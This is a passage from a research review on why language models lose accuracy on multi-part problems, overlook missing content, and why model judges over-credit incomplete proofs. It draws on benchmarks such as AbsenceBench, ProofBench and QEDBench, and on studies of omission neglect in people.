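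The better experiment gives models the same questions separately and together. *REST* (Pan, Pei et al., 2025) did this with 34 models, placing every question equally often in each position. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller et al., 2026) made the same comparison with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. The table gives results from both studies. GSM8K consists of school word problems, AIME is a hard competition, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

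| Model | Questions | Alone | Together | Questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 96.2% | 96.2% | 3 to 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 52.5% | 2 to 5 |
| o4-mini | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 2 to 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 49.1% | 23.6% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | GPQA-Diamond | 83.2% | 79.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPQA-Diamond | 89.5% | 88.7% | 6 |

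Difficulty matters more than the number of questions. DeepSeek-R1 could answer up to a dozen easy questions at once with no loss, but its score fell 29 points on sets of two to five hard ones. *DialogueReason* (2025) found the same pattern in Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with the clearest declines on AIME and GPQA. Models can handle far more items when the task is much simpler, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. On such tasks, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found only a slight decline between 20 and 100 items and a near-collapse only beyond 1,000. The order of the items made little difference.

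In a stricter test, Li and colleagues combined only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts. They measured accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs, so lucky successes during selection could not create a false decline. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond with ten questions in a prompt. It had already answered these questions correctly on their own, so the loss must come from combining them.

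Accuracy counts a wrong answer and a missing one alike, so these figures don't show how many of the lost answers were omissions.

### Four explanations

#### Less reasoning for each part

A learned habit about answer length has the best support. Li and colleagues set no limit on each question, and most responses used less than a quarter of the available space, yet the models spent fewer reasoning tokens per question as the number of questions grew. If a question receives T(1) tokens alone and T(k) among k questions, then approximately

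T(k)/T(1) = kᵐ,

where the median value of m was −0.54 across the open-weight models and datasets. With four questions, each one receives about 47% of the reasoning it would get alone.

The reduction was proportionally about the same for long and short questions, but its effects differed. Suppose that one part of a problem takes 8,000 tokens when asked alone and needs at least 6,000, while another takes 4,000 and needs only 1,000. In a set of four, the first gets about 3,800 tokens and the model probably fails it. The second gets about 1,900, which is still enough. The hardest part is the most likely to fail, even though it still gets the most tokens.

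The cause of this habit is unknown. Li and colleagues examined OLMo 3 7B after each of three training stages, and its reasoning shrank at similar rates each time. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards final answers that can be checked, therefore did not create the habit, at least in this model, but it did reduce the accompanying loss of accuracy.

Pan and colleagues blame overthinking instead, and found that models trained to reason concisely lost less accuracy when given several questions at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models both scored 83.4% on single questions. With several questions at once, the one trained to reason concisely fell to 73.2% and the other to 42.5%. The two accounts are compatible if concise models need fewer tokens to solve a problem. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no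 difference, so the models were not simply reaching the limit.

#### Competition for attention

Many requirements may also interfere with one another, even if the prompt stays the same length. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and reported the latest value for each label. With the length of the stream fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two labels to below 5% with 46. Such interference explains lost keywords better than a lost part (c), since a model that can include 500 words can presumably keep track of four questions. The experiment measured the models' behaviour, not their internal attention.

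#### Distance from the request

Thousands of tokens may separate the last part of a long solution from the question. Several experiments in Kutomanov's review suggest that this distance makes models more likely to miss requirements. In dialogues of up to 20 turns, the share of requirements that models followed rose 22.3 percentage points when all of them were repeated at the end. When Mittal combined formatting requirements with a second task, compliance fell most for requirements that applied at the end of the answer, and repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored it to 90–100%. Repetition also adds emphasis, so distance may not explain all of the improvement.

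#### Errors carried forward

A wrong formula in part (b) can ruin part (c). *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this. Models did worse on word problems when the user revealed the details over several turns than when the user gave the whole problem at once. They partly recovered when the researchers removed the models' own earlier replies, which had often led to mistakes. A model writing a long solution also works from its own earlier text, though it has the full question from the start.

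Errors carried from one part to the next can't easily explain the losses that Pan and Li and their colleagues measured, because the questions in each prompt were independent. In a real multi-part problem, such errors could add to those losses. They would more often produce a wrong result than a missing one, unless the model notices a contradiction and gives up.

### From 500 keywords to four hard parts

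The keyword results don't apply directly to multi-part problems, because including a word takes one token and almost no thought, while proving half of a classification may take thousands of tokens. GPT-5.5's near-perfect score with 5,000 words is therefore weak evidence that it will establish all of four required results, and a 2025 model's failures at 500 words don't show that it would forget one of four questions.

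Keyword requirements seem unusually easy, even compared with others that a program can check. In another 2026 experiment that Kutomanov reviews, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no answer satisfied all of them. Requirements can also make the mathematics less accurate. In Mittal's study, adding a formatting requirement lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%.

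The experiments with several hard questions are a better guide, and they suggest that three or four parts can be enough to cause losses. The effect is much smaller in Claude Opus 5 than in the older and smaller models, at least on science questions with short answers. Claude Opus 5 averaged 689 output tokens per question, which suggests that those questions were not very demanding for it. A research problem could take far more reasoning and leave the model less spare capacity.

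Independent questions still differ from the parts of one problem, which often share work. Li and colleagues leave dependent tasks to future work, and dependence could either help or hurt. In the problem about Sₙ, for example, a model asked for (c) alone would have to derive part (b)'s formula again. A fair comparison of joint and separate answers has to allow for this, for example by including the earlier results in the prompt for a later part.

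## Why people and models overlook what is absent

An incomplete answer misleads only a reader who doesn't notice what is missing. Language models are much worse at noticing missing content than at spotting errors in the text. The evidence about people is more mixed.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models had to list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 items are of three kinds:

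- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, averaging about 4,700 tokens
- sequences of numbers in rising, falling or random order, averaging about 1,500 tokens
- changes to computer code taken from GitHub, with 10 to 200 changed lines and an average of about 1,700 tokens

A simple program could solve every item by comparing the two texts. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of its listed lines that are really missing, so a model that copies out the whole original scores badly. The table shows six of the results, in per cent.

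| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Extended thinking helped a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the two texts combined.

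Fu and colleagues also reversed the task for three models, inserting lines from Harry Potter into poems and code instead of deleting lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When finding deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter is conspicuous in a computer program. Inserting lines from similar poems or programs would have been a fairer test.

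The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a run of consecutive missing lines is easier to reproduce than scattered single ones. If the same holds for solutions, an answer that lacks one of five results is harder to recognize as incomplete than one that lacks three.

### The attention explanation

The models in this test are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the tokens before it. Each earlier token has a *key*, a list of numbers, and the tokens whose keys match best contribute most to the result. Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard to find because a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy, so the model has nothing to attend to.

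To test this, they marked each gap in the copy with a placeholder, either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The table gives average scores over the three kinds of text.

| Model | No placeholder | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

These large gains fit the explanation, but they don't show that attention is the cause. A placeholder would make the task easier for any reader, including a person. The reader can go to the gap, note the line before it and look up the next line in the original, instead of comparing hundreds of lines. The wording of the placeholder also mattered, even though both versions provide something to attend to.

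Attention cannot be an absolute barrier either. The deleted lines still have keys in the original, so a model can in principle take each original line and search for its match in the copy. Claude and Gemini scored above 95% on numbers, so they must have done something equivalent. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis, and they did not examine attention inside any model.

### Reviewing without a complete copy

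Reviewing a solution is harder than the task models face in AbsenceBench, because the reviewer has the problem and the answer but no complete copy to compare it with, and must infer what should appear. Placeholders can't help the reviewer, because whoever inserts them must already know where the gaps are.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation. Judge models read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it, and looked for faults in the note. The researchers had deleted one fact from 293 notes and added or altered something in another 202. They measured how often a judge rated the faulty note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. Eight versions of the judge scored 79–94% on added or altered content but 50–63% on omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern.

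Telling the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. The two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the intact ones.

The judges did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. When a judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 57.0% to 63.4%, but it reached 78.6% when it gave a separate verdict on each fact.

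A mathematics problem is usually much shorter than a consultation and states most of its requirements, so they should be easier to list. But deciding whether a proof establishes a listed item is harder than finding an allergy in a note.

#### What checking a list can't reveal

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical reason why omissions are harder to find than wrong items, which applies equally to people and models. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a given item belongs in a list. The reviewer can find each wrong item with one check, because the item is in the list. But if two possible correct lists differ only in items that the reviewer never thinks of, every check gives the same result whichever list is correct, so the reviewer can't tell whether the list under review is complete.

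Suppose an answer lists 1, 5, 7, 11 and 13 as the numbers n up to 20 that divide Sₙ, the sum of the first n squares. All five are correct, and rechecking them won't reveal that 17 and 19 are missing. The reviewer can still find them by testing the other 15 numbers. Without an upper limit, only a proof that no other n works can confirm that the list is complete, so an answer that omits the proof gives the reviewer no way to confirm that nothing is missing.

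Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 as a reviewer on lists where every item was easy to check. The model received 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfy it. It caught 94% of the wrong words the researchers had added and named 64% of the correct words they had removed. But when the list was already right, it still proposed removals 64% of the time and additions 54% of the time. After subtracting these false alarms, its detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and the 9 points could be due to chance.

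A model that works through all 15 words before answering might do much better. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compile such lists itself, letting it reason raised its F1 score from 67% to 98%.

Newer models still have trouble noticing what is missing from pictures. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited an essential part out of pictures of objects and asked five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to list every part they could see. Each model listed the missing part for between 20% and 49% of the edited pictures. The models may have listed the parts such an object normally has. If so, knowing what ought to be there can also make its absence harder to notice, at least when the reader doesn't check each part separately.

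### Omission neglect in people

In psychology, *omission neglect* is people's tendency to judge by the information they have without noticing that something relevant is missing. Hernandez writes in *Benefits of deciding now and not later* that it often leads to confident judgments based on weak evidence. Much of the research is about consumer products.

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments with students. In the first, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the researchers took the comments away and asked which features matter most in judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about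 and 1.23 of the other four. The comments had influenced what they thought a description should cover.

Prior knowledge seems to protect against this. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles named an average of 2.22 features from their own set and 1.78 from the other. The difference is not significant, but the group is very small.

A comparison also helps people notice what is missing. In the second experiment, 83 students read about a car with three good features. Those who read only this description rated the car 1.29 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who also read about a second car, described by six other features, rated the first car 0.66. Unlike the first group, they did not treat the first car's three features as more important than the rest.

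The third experiment is the most relevant to grading. In it, 98 students read about three features of a car, divided 100% of importance among the features on a list, and then rated the car. Some had a list of nine features, and others had only the three they had read about. Both lists ended with "all other attributes". The three described features received 34.7% of the importance on the long list and 80.8% on the short one. Students with the long list also rated the car about 1.3 points lower.

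So the "all other attributes" line did little to remind students of the six features missing from the short list. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a similar result from 1978, when Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how often various faults stop a car from starting. When the researchers left three of the six faults off the list, people shifted weight to the remaining three instead of to "all other problems". Ending a grading checklist with "anything else missing?" will therefore probably not make up for forgetting to list a required result.

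The timing of the instructions can matter for models too. When Fu and colleagues put the instructions after the two texts instead of before them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%, though its scores on numbers and code barely changed.

Warning people that information may be missing also reduces omission neglect, but someone has to give the warning, as *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* points out. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that people notice omissions without prompting more often when they think concretely rather than abstractly.

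None of these experiments involved mathematics. The students also weren't told what a description should contain, whereas a grader can compare the answer with the problem statement. Omission neglect may therefore be weaker in grading, especially when each requirement in the problem has its own number.

### People checking model-written text

Studies of people reviewing AI-written text don't consistently show that omissions are harder to find than errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the errors, so people may not share the models' particular difficulty with omissions. However, this is only one study, and messages to patients are very different from proofs.

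Experts can notice omissions when they know what the text should contain. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to assess a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The scientists noticed incomplete answers without being asked to look for them. One answer about testing an array of microphones was accurate, but the expert saw that it left out the main test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array. A reader who knew only the answer could not have noticed the omission.

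Ten of the scientists also used a list of 20 error types. It appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and citation errors. They had already noticed incompleteness without the list, so the study provides little evidence about whether such a list helps readers who don't know the subject.

Assessing completeness separately may also help. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts assessed AI-written drug documents on seven qualities, including completeness, and found that the drafts lacked group sizes, doses and results for control groups. An expert would expect to find these standard contents. A new proof has fewer, which is one reason First Proof's referees had to work out the hard step themselves before they could look for it.

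*One note in three* (2026) concludes that finding omissions in AI-written clinical notes is still mainly a job for human reviewers, because automated checks catch only some of them. If doctors also miss most omissions, as they did in the experiment with patient messages, many will get past both the automated checks and the reviewers.

### Why line-by-line checking passes an incomplete answer

A reader who checks a solution line by line asks whether each statement is true and follows from the earlier ones. Every line of the flawed sum-of-squares answer passes this check. The answer never mentions even numbers or multiples of 3, so it contains no false claim about them for the reader to catch.

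Fox and colleagues tested a close equivalent. They told some judges only to check that the transcript supported everything in the note. The simplest of these judges scored 87.5% on added or altered content but 50.0% on omissions, no better than chance.

The layout of the flawed answer makes its gaps harder to see. It has a paragraph for each lettered part of the problem, and (b) and (c) end with sentences that begin "Thus" and "Hence". A reader may assume these paragraphs cover everything the problem requires, much as the students judged what matters in a bicycle by the comments they had read. The last sentence says that every n coprime to 6 has the required property, and a reader who expects a complete classification could easily read this as "exactly the n coprime to 6".

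The reader should instead start from the problem and ask, for each required result, "Which lines establish this?" For (b), the reader looks for a closed form and finds none. For the second half of (c), it helps to ask about a particular number, such as "Which line shows that n = 2 doesn't work?", and the reader will find that no line does. These questions are easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" because the reader knows what to search for.

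A missing result can go unnoticed if it is mentioned elsewhere. When Fox and colleagues deleted a fact from one place in a note but left a full restatement elsewhere, their most sensitive method flagged only 4 of 57 notes. The same could happen in a solution: if (c) had begun with "By the formula in (b)", many readers would assume that (b) contains a formula. The reader has to find the lines that derive the result and check them one by one.

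The method also depends on a correct list of required results, because a reader who checks only for the problem's three lettered parts may never look for the n = 2 result.

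## Automatic graders that give too much credit to unfinished proofs

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use judge models to score proofs. Without a marking scheme, these models tend to give unfinished proofs too many points. A scheme reduces the problem considerably, partly because it lists what the judge should look for. But few studies counted omissions separately from errors.

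### How a judge model grades a proof

The judge receives the problem and the solution, and sometimes a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. It usually returns a score, an explanation and a list of errors. In some studies the judge only decides whether the solution is valid, but most olympiad studies use the contest scale of 0 to 7.

Researchers then compare the judge's scores with those of experts. The average error is the average size of the difference, regardless of sign. The bias is the average of the judge's score minus the expert's, so a positive bias means the judge gives too much credit on average. Many studies also report a correlation, which shows whether the judge gives higher scores to better solutions.

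Suppose experts give three solutions 0, 3 and 7 points, and a judge gives them 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is 0.997, but the average error is 1.67 points and the bias is +1.67, because both wrong scores are too high. A judge's scores can therefore correlate highly with experts' scores and still give unfinished work too much credit.

### Partial credit in a single pass

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on two sets of model-written solutions. For one set, experts graded solutions to 90 problems from the IMO shortlist on a scale of 1 to 4. The other set came from 385 solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO, which human judges had scored from 0 to 7. Because so many of these solutions scored zero, the researchers kept only about one in seven of those.

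At first, the judge saw only the problem and the solution. On the IMO and USAMO solutions, its score was within one point of the human score 32% of the time. Giving every solution the most common grade would have come that close 56% of the time. On the shortlist problems, the judge did better than this baseline, with 50% against 31%.

The judge was good at telling complete solutions from incomplete ones, but it almost never gave an incomplete solution fewer than 3 points. A solution with no progress could therefore receive nearly half marks.

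The experts' grade 3 comes close to measuring omissions, because it means that a solution proves substantial parts of the argument but omits one. Mahdavi and colleagues converted this grade to 5 points out of 7. The judge mostly over-scored solutions worth 0 to 4 points, so it inflated the grades of these lower-scoring solutions more than those of solutions with one part missing. The study doesn't show whether the missing part was a required result or a step in a proof, because the experts had labels for faults such as circular reasoning and miscalculation but none for a missing result.

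#### A marking scheme made from known solutions

To improve partial credit, Mahdavi and colleagues split the grading into five steps, each with its own call to the model:

1. Sort known solutions, collected from an online forum, into groups that use similar ideas.
2. Find the group most similar to the solution under review.
3. Break a reference solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
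4. Divide seven points among these steps.
5. Look for errors in the solution, including contradictions with the reference solution, and award the points.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the solution under review, so the program can do them once per problem. In a variant based on milestones, the judge awards points for intermediate statements that the solution proves, even if the wording differs.

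| Method | Average error, IMO and USAMO | Within one point | Average error, shortlist | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| With a similar reference solution | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| All five steps, with milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |

Giving the judge only a reference solution made little difference when it graded the IMO and USAMO solutions. Most of the improvement came when the judge also had a marking scheme. Averaging several single-pass scores did not consistently help, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

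### Reference solution, marking scheme, both or neither

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of help more systematically. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 competition problems and 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions, and experts used these schemes as a guide to score the solutions from 0 to 7. The average score was 2.41 and the median was 1.

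One grading scheme, for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO on polynomials with a non-real root, sets how much credit an unfinished proof can earn. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to n = k + 1, a step that models missed even in dozens of extra attempts. The three later stages are worth 2 points each, so a solution that stops after the first of them can earn at most 3 points.

The table shows each judge's average error, with its bias in brackets.

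| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

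Without a marking scheme or reference solution, every judge was too generous. The marking scheme corrected this much better than the reference solution did. Every judge was more generous with both documents than with the scheme alone, probably mainly because the prompts differed. The prompt for the scheme alone required the judge to follow it exactly, while the prompt for both documents described the scheme as advisory. When Ma and colleagues gave three of the judges both documents with strict instructions, most of the extra generosity disappeared. Gemini's bias, for example, fell from +0.63 to +0.32.

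The table probably overstates how much a grading scheme would help elsewhere, because the judges used the same schemes as the experts. When o3 received a newly generated scheme along with the reference solution, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote the scheme. With only the reference solution, the error was 1.33, so a new scheme kept between a third and a half of the benefit.

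#### Where the extra points went

Ma and colleagues also compared o3's scores with and without the two documents. Proofs that o3 gave 0 to 2 points with the documents received 1.7 points more on average without them. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because scores selected for being low include some that were low by accident.

Ma and colleagues then read the 20 proofs on which the two scores differed most. In 80% of these, a polished presentation hid a fundamental logical error. In one case, o3 gave 7 points without the documents but 1 point with them, because it then detected that an inequality fails for some values. The clearest over-scoring in this study therefore involves errors rather than missing steps. Under the flexible prompt, the judge had to explain which checkpoints a solution had earned, but Ma and colleagues compared only total scores, so they don't report how often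 a judge gave points for a missing checkpoint.

The scores are still useful for choosing the most complete of several drafts. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and judges chose one proof per problem. The best judge was o3 with both documents, using the median score from five runs. Experts gave the proofs it chose an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

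### Credit for gaps that the judge mentions

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses university mathematics instead of competition problems. Five models wrote solutions to 272 problems from ten subjects. 48 experts graded the solutions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass, and seven judge models then graded the same solutions.

The experts passed 67.7% of the solutions. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, passing 72.2%, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the solutions that the experts had passed (about 8% of all solutions) and passed 39.6% of those that they had failed (about 13% of all solutions). GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the solutions that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

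The bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that were on average 0.36 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalised standard steps that experts accept without proof.

#### Proofs that stop in mid-sentence

Some solutions broke off because the model reached its output limit or the generation failed. In the most extreme example, from a problem about algorithms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 restated the theorem, wrote that it would prove both directions separately, and stopped in the middle of the word "separately". It had proved neither direction. The experts gave the solution 0, but five judge models gave it between 0.5 and 0.75.

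Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote that the solution contained no actual proof, but they gave it credit anyway. In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, by contrast, judges mostly failed to detect the missing facts. Asking Grok and Gemini "is anything missing?" would not have helped, because they had already noticed the omission. They needed a rule for how many points to take off, such as the cap in the USAMO scheme.

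An obvious gap can also lead graders to miss an error. Another solution from the same subject relied on a false bound and then broke off. Three judges gave it 0.5 or 0.75 and faulted only the missing ending. The expert faulted the bound, which was the main step of the proof.

Judges can also miss when a solution substitutes a narrower claim for the one it was asked to prove. One problem asks for a proof that every cut in a graph, finite or infinite, is a disjoint union of minimal cuts. GPT-5 Pro assumed that the graph was finite and proved only that case. The expert took off points, but GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave full marks. GPT-5.2 Pro listed the finite graph as part of an appropriate framework. The judges' prompt, as printed, has places for the marking scheme and the solution but none for the problem, so the judges may have had to work out from the scheme what the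 solution was supposed to prove.

The judges gave their scores first and explained them only when asked afterwards, so the explanations may not describe how they reached the scores. Gonzalez and colleagues don't report how many solutions broke off or lacked a required result. The general marking scale doesn't help separate these cases, because a proof that misses a small edge case gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof of a different statement gets 0.

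#### Two kinds of marking scheme

Each problem had two marking schemes. The expert scheme accepts standard graduate-level theorems and steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific scheme follows the textbook's definitions and penalises advanced theorems that the solution doesn't derive. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the schemes, and the experts revised them.

GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts about equally well under both schemes. The correlation was 0.69 with the expert scheme and 0.67 with the other, and the average errors were 0.13 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of correctness affects its grades more than the scheme's instructions do.

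The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The experts graded only with the expert scheme, so a judge that followed the course-specific scheme perfectly should have agreed with them less. The small difference could mean that the judge ignored the extra rules, or that the rules affected few solutions. The result also does not contradict Ma and colleagues, because they compared judges with and without a scheme, while the judge in QEDBench always had one.

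### Newer judges and incomplete arguments

More recently, Kong and colleagues gave models 888 model-written proofs that experts had already checked. The models had to decide whether each proof was valid, without a reference solution or a marking scheme.

The experts read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors from minor ones. Under their guidelines, proving only one direction of an equivalence is a fatal error, so a proof of only half of a classification fails. In one example, the task is to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle but never proves that a shortest curve exists, which the expert marked as a fatal error.

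| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 62% of the flawed proofs. Such figures make the judges look somewhat more lenient than they were, because a proof counted as flawed even if it contained only a minor error. For example, of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 11 had no error except a reference to the wrong earlier step.

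Of these studies, only this one counts incomplete arguments separately. The category covers proofs that omit a necessary case, a boundary condition or a key derivation, or that stop before reaching their conclusion. GPT-5.5 accepted 14 such proofs, and the much smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 45.

Kong and colleagues don't say how many of the 888 proofs were incomplete, but the two counts give a rough minimum. If each proof's fault had the same label for both judges, at least 45 proofs were incomplete, and GPT-5.5 missed at most 31% of them (14 of 45). It missed about 27% of all flawed proofs, so incomplete arguments don't seem to have been much harder for it to catch than other faults. Deleting results from complete proofs would be a more direct test.

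The category doesn't include every kind of omission. GPT-5.5 also accepted 51 proofs with an unjustified logical leap, which asserts an important step without proving it. Many failed solutions in First Proof had this fault. Kong and colleagues counted such leaps as reasoning errors, but a leap is also an omission when the asserted step is itself a required result.

A judge can also reject an incomplete proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also scored the judges on whether they found the right fault, GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs dropped from 73.3 to 55.1. Someone who used its explanation to complete a proof would often work on the wrong step.

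### Checking a proof in separate modules

The judges described so far mostly read a whole proof at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose dividing it into modules, much as a program for machine-checked proofs requires, but writing the modules in ordinary language. The method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each module states its premises and its conclusion and gives a proof. The model may not repair or strengthen the argument, and an optional second check compares the new version with the original.
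2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the premises and conclusions of the other modules that this one uses, and assumes that those modules are correct.
3. Another call to the model reviews all the reported faults and discards those that are too minor for the chosen level of strictness.
4. The program repeats the process and combines the results. One remaining error in any run is enough to reject the proof.

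In one olympiad solution, a module showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later module used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The model caught the mistake when it had only the two statements and a short proof to compare.

#### Results on First Proof

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on solutions from First Proof's second batch, using the human referees' reports as the standard. They kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5 carried out each step and could search the web for definitions and cited results, but it could not search GitHub or First Proof's site.

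Precision is the share of errors reported by the method that match an error the referees found. Recall is the share of the errors the referees found that the method also reports. The table gives the results of a single run.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Separate modules | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The difference in recall is about three of the 24 errors, which could be luck. But the method also gave a better balance of precision and recall on 200 competition proofs and on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. With more runs on the First Proof solutions, its recall rose to 0.71, while the judge that read the whole proof barely improved, possibly because it missed the same errors every time.

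#### A missing result has no module

We can learn little from these results about silent omissions, because the benchmark requires an exact quotation of the faulty passage for each error. The benchmark can include a claim made without proof, such as a sentence in one solution to Problem 8 that asserts the crucial relation between tropical linear spaces. But if a solution never mentions a required result, there is no sentence to quote.

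Barkallah and colleagues also excluded all solutions from one of the four systems because each contained so many errors. If this was System D, which had the most failures, the benchmark excludes 9D, the clearest case of a missing final result.

Like line-by-line checking, checking modules one by one can't reveal a missing result. Every module of the flawed answer about Sₙ would be correct.

For First Proof, however, the researchers added a check that compares the theorem in the rewritten proof with the original problem. If the theorem is only that every n coprime to 6 divides Sₙ, this check should reveal that the problem was to find all n that divide Sₙ. If the rewriting model instead copies the full classification from the problem into the theorem, the theorem no longer follows from the modules, and the proof should fail the check of its final step.

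Both methods in the table used such a check, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The check also works only if the rewriting model follows its instructions not to supply the missing half.

### Valid proofs by another route

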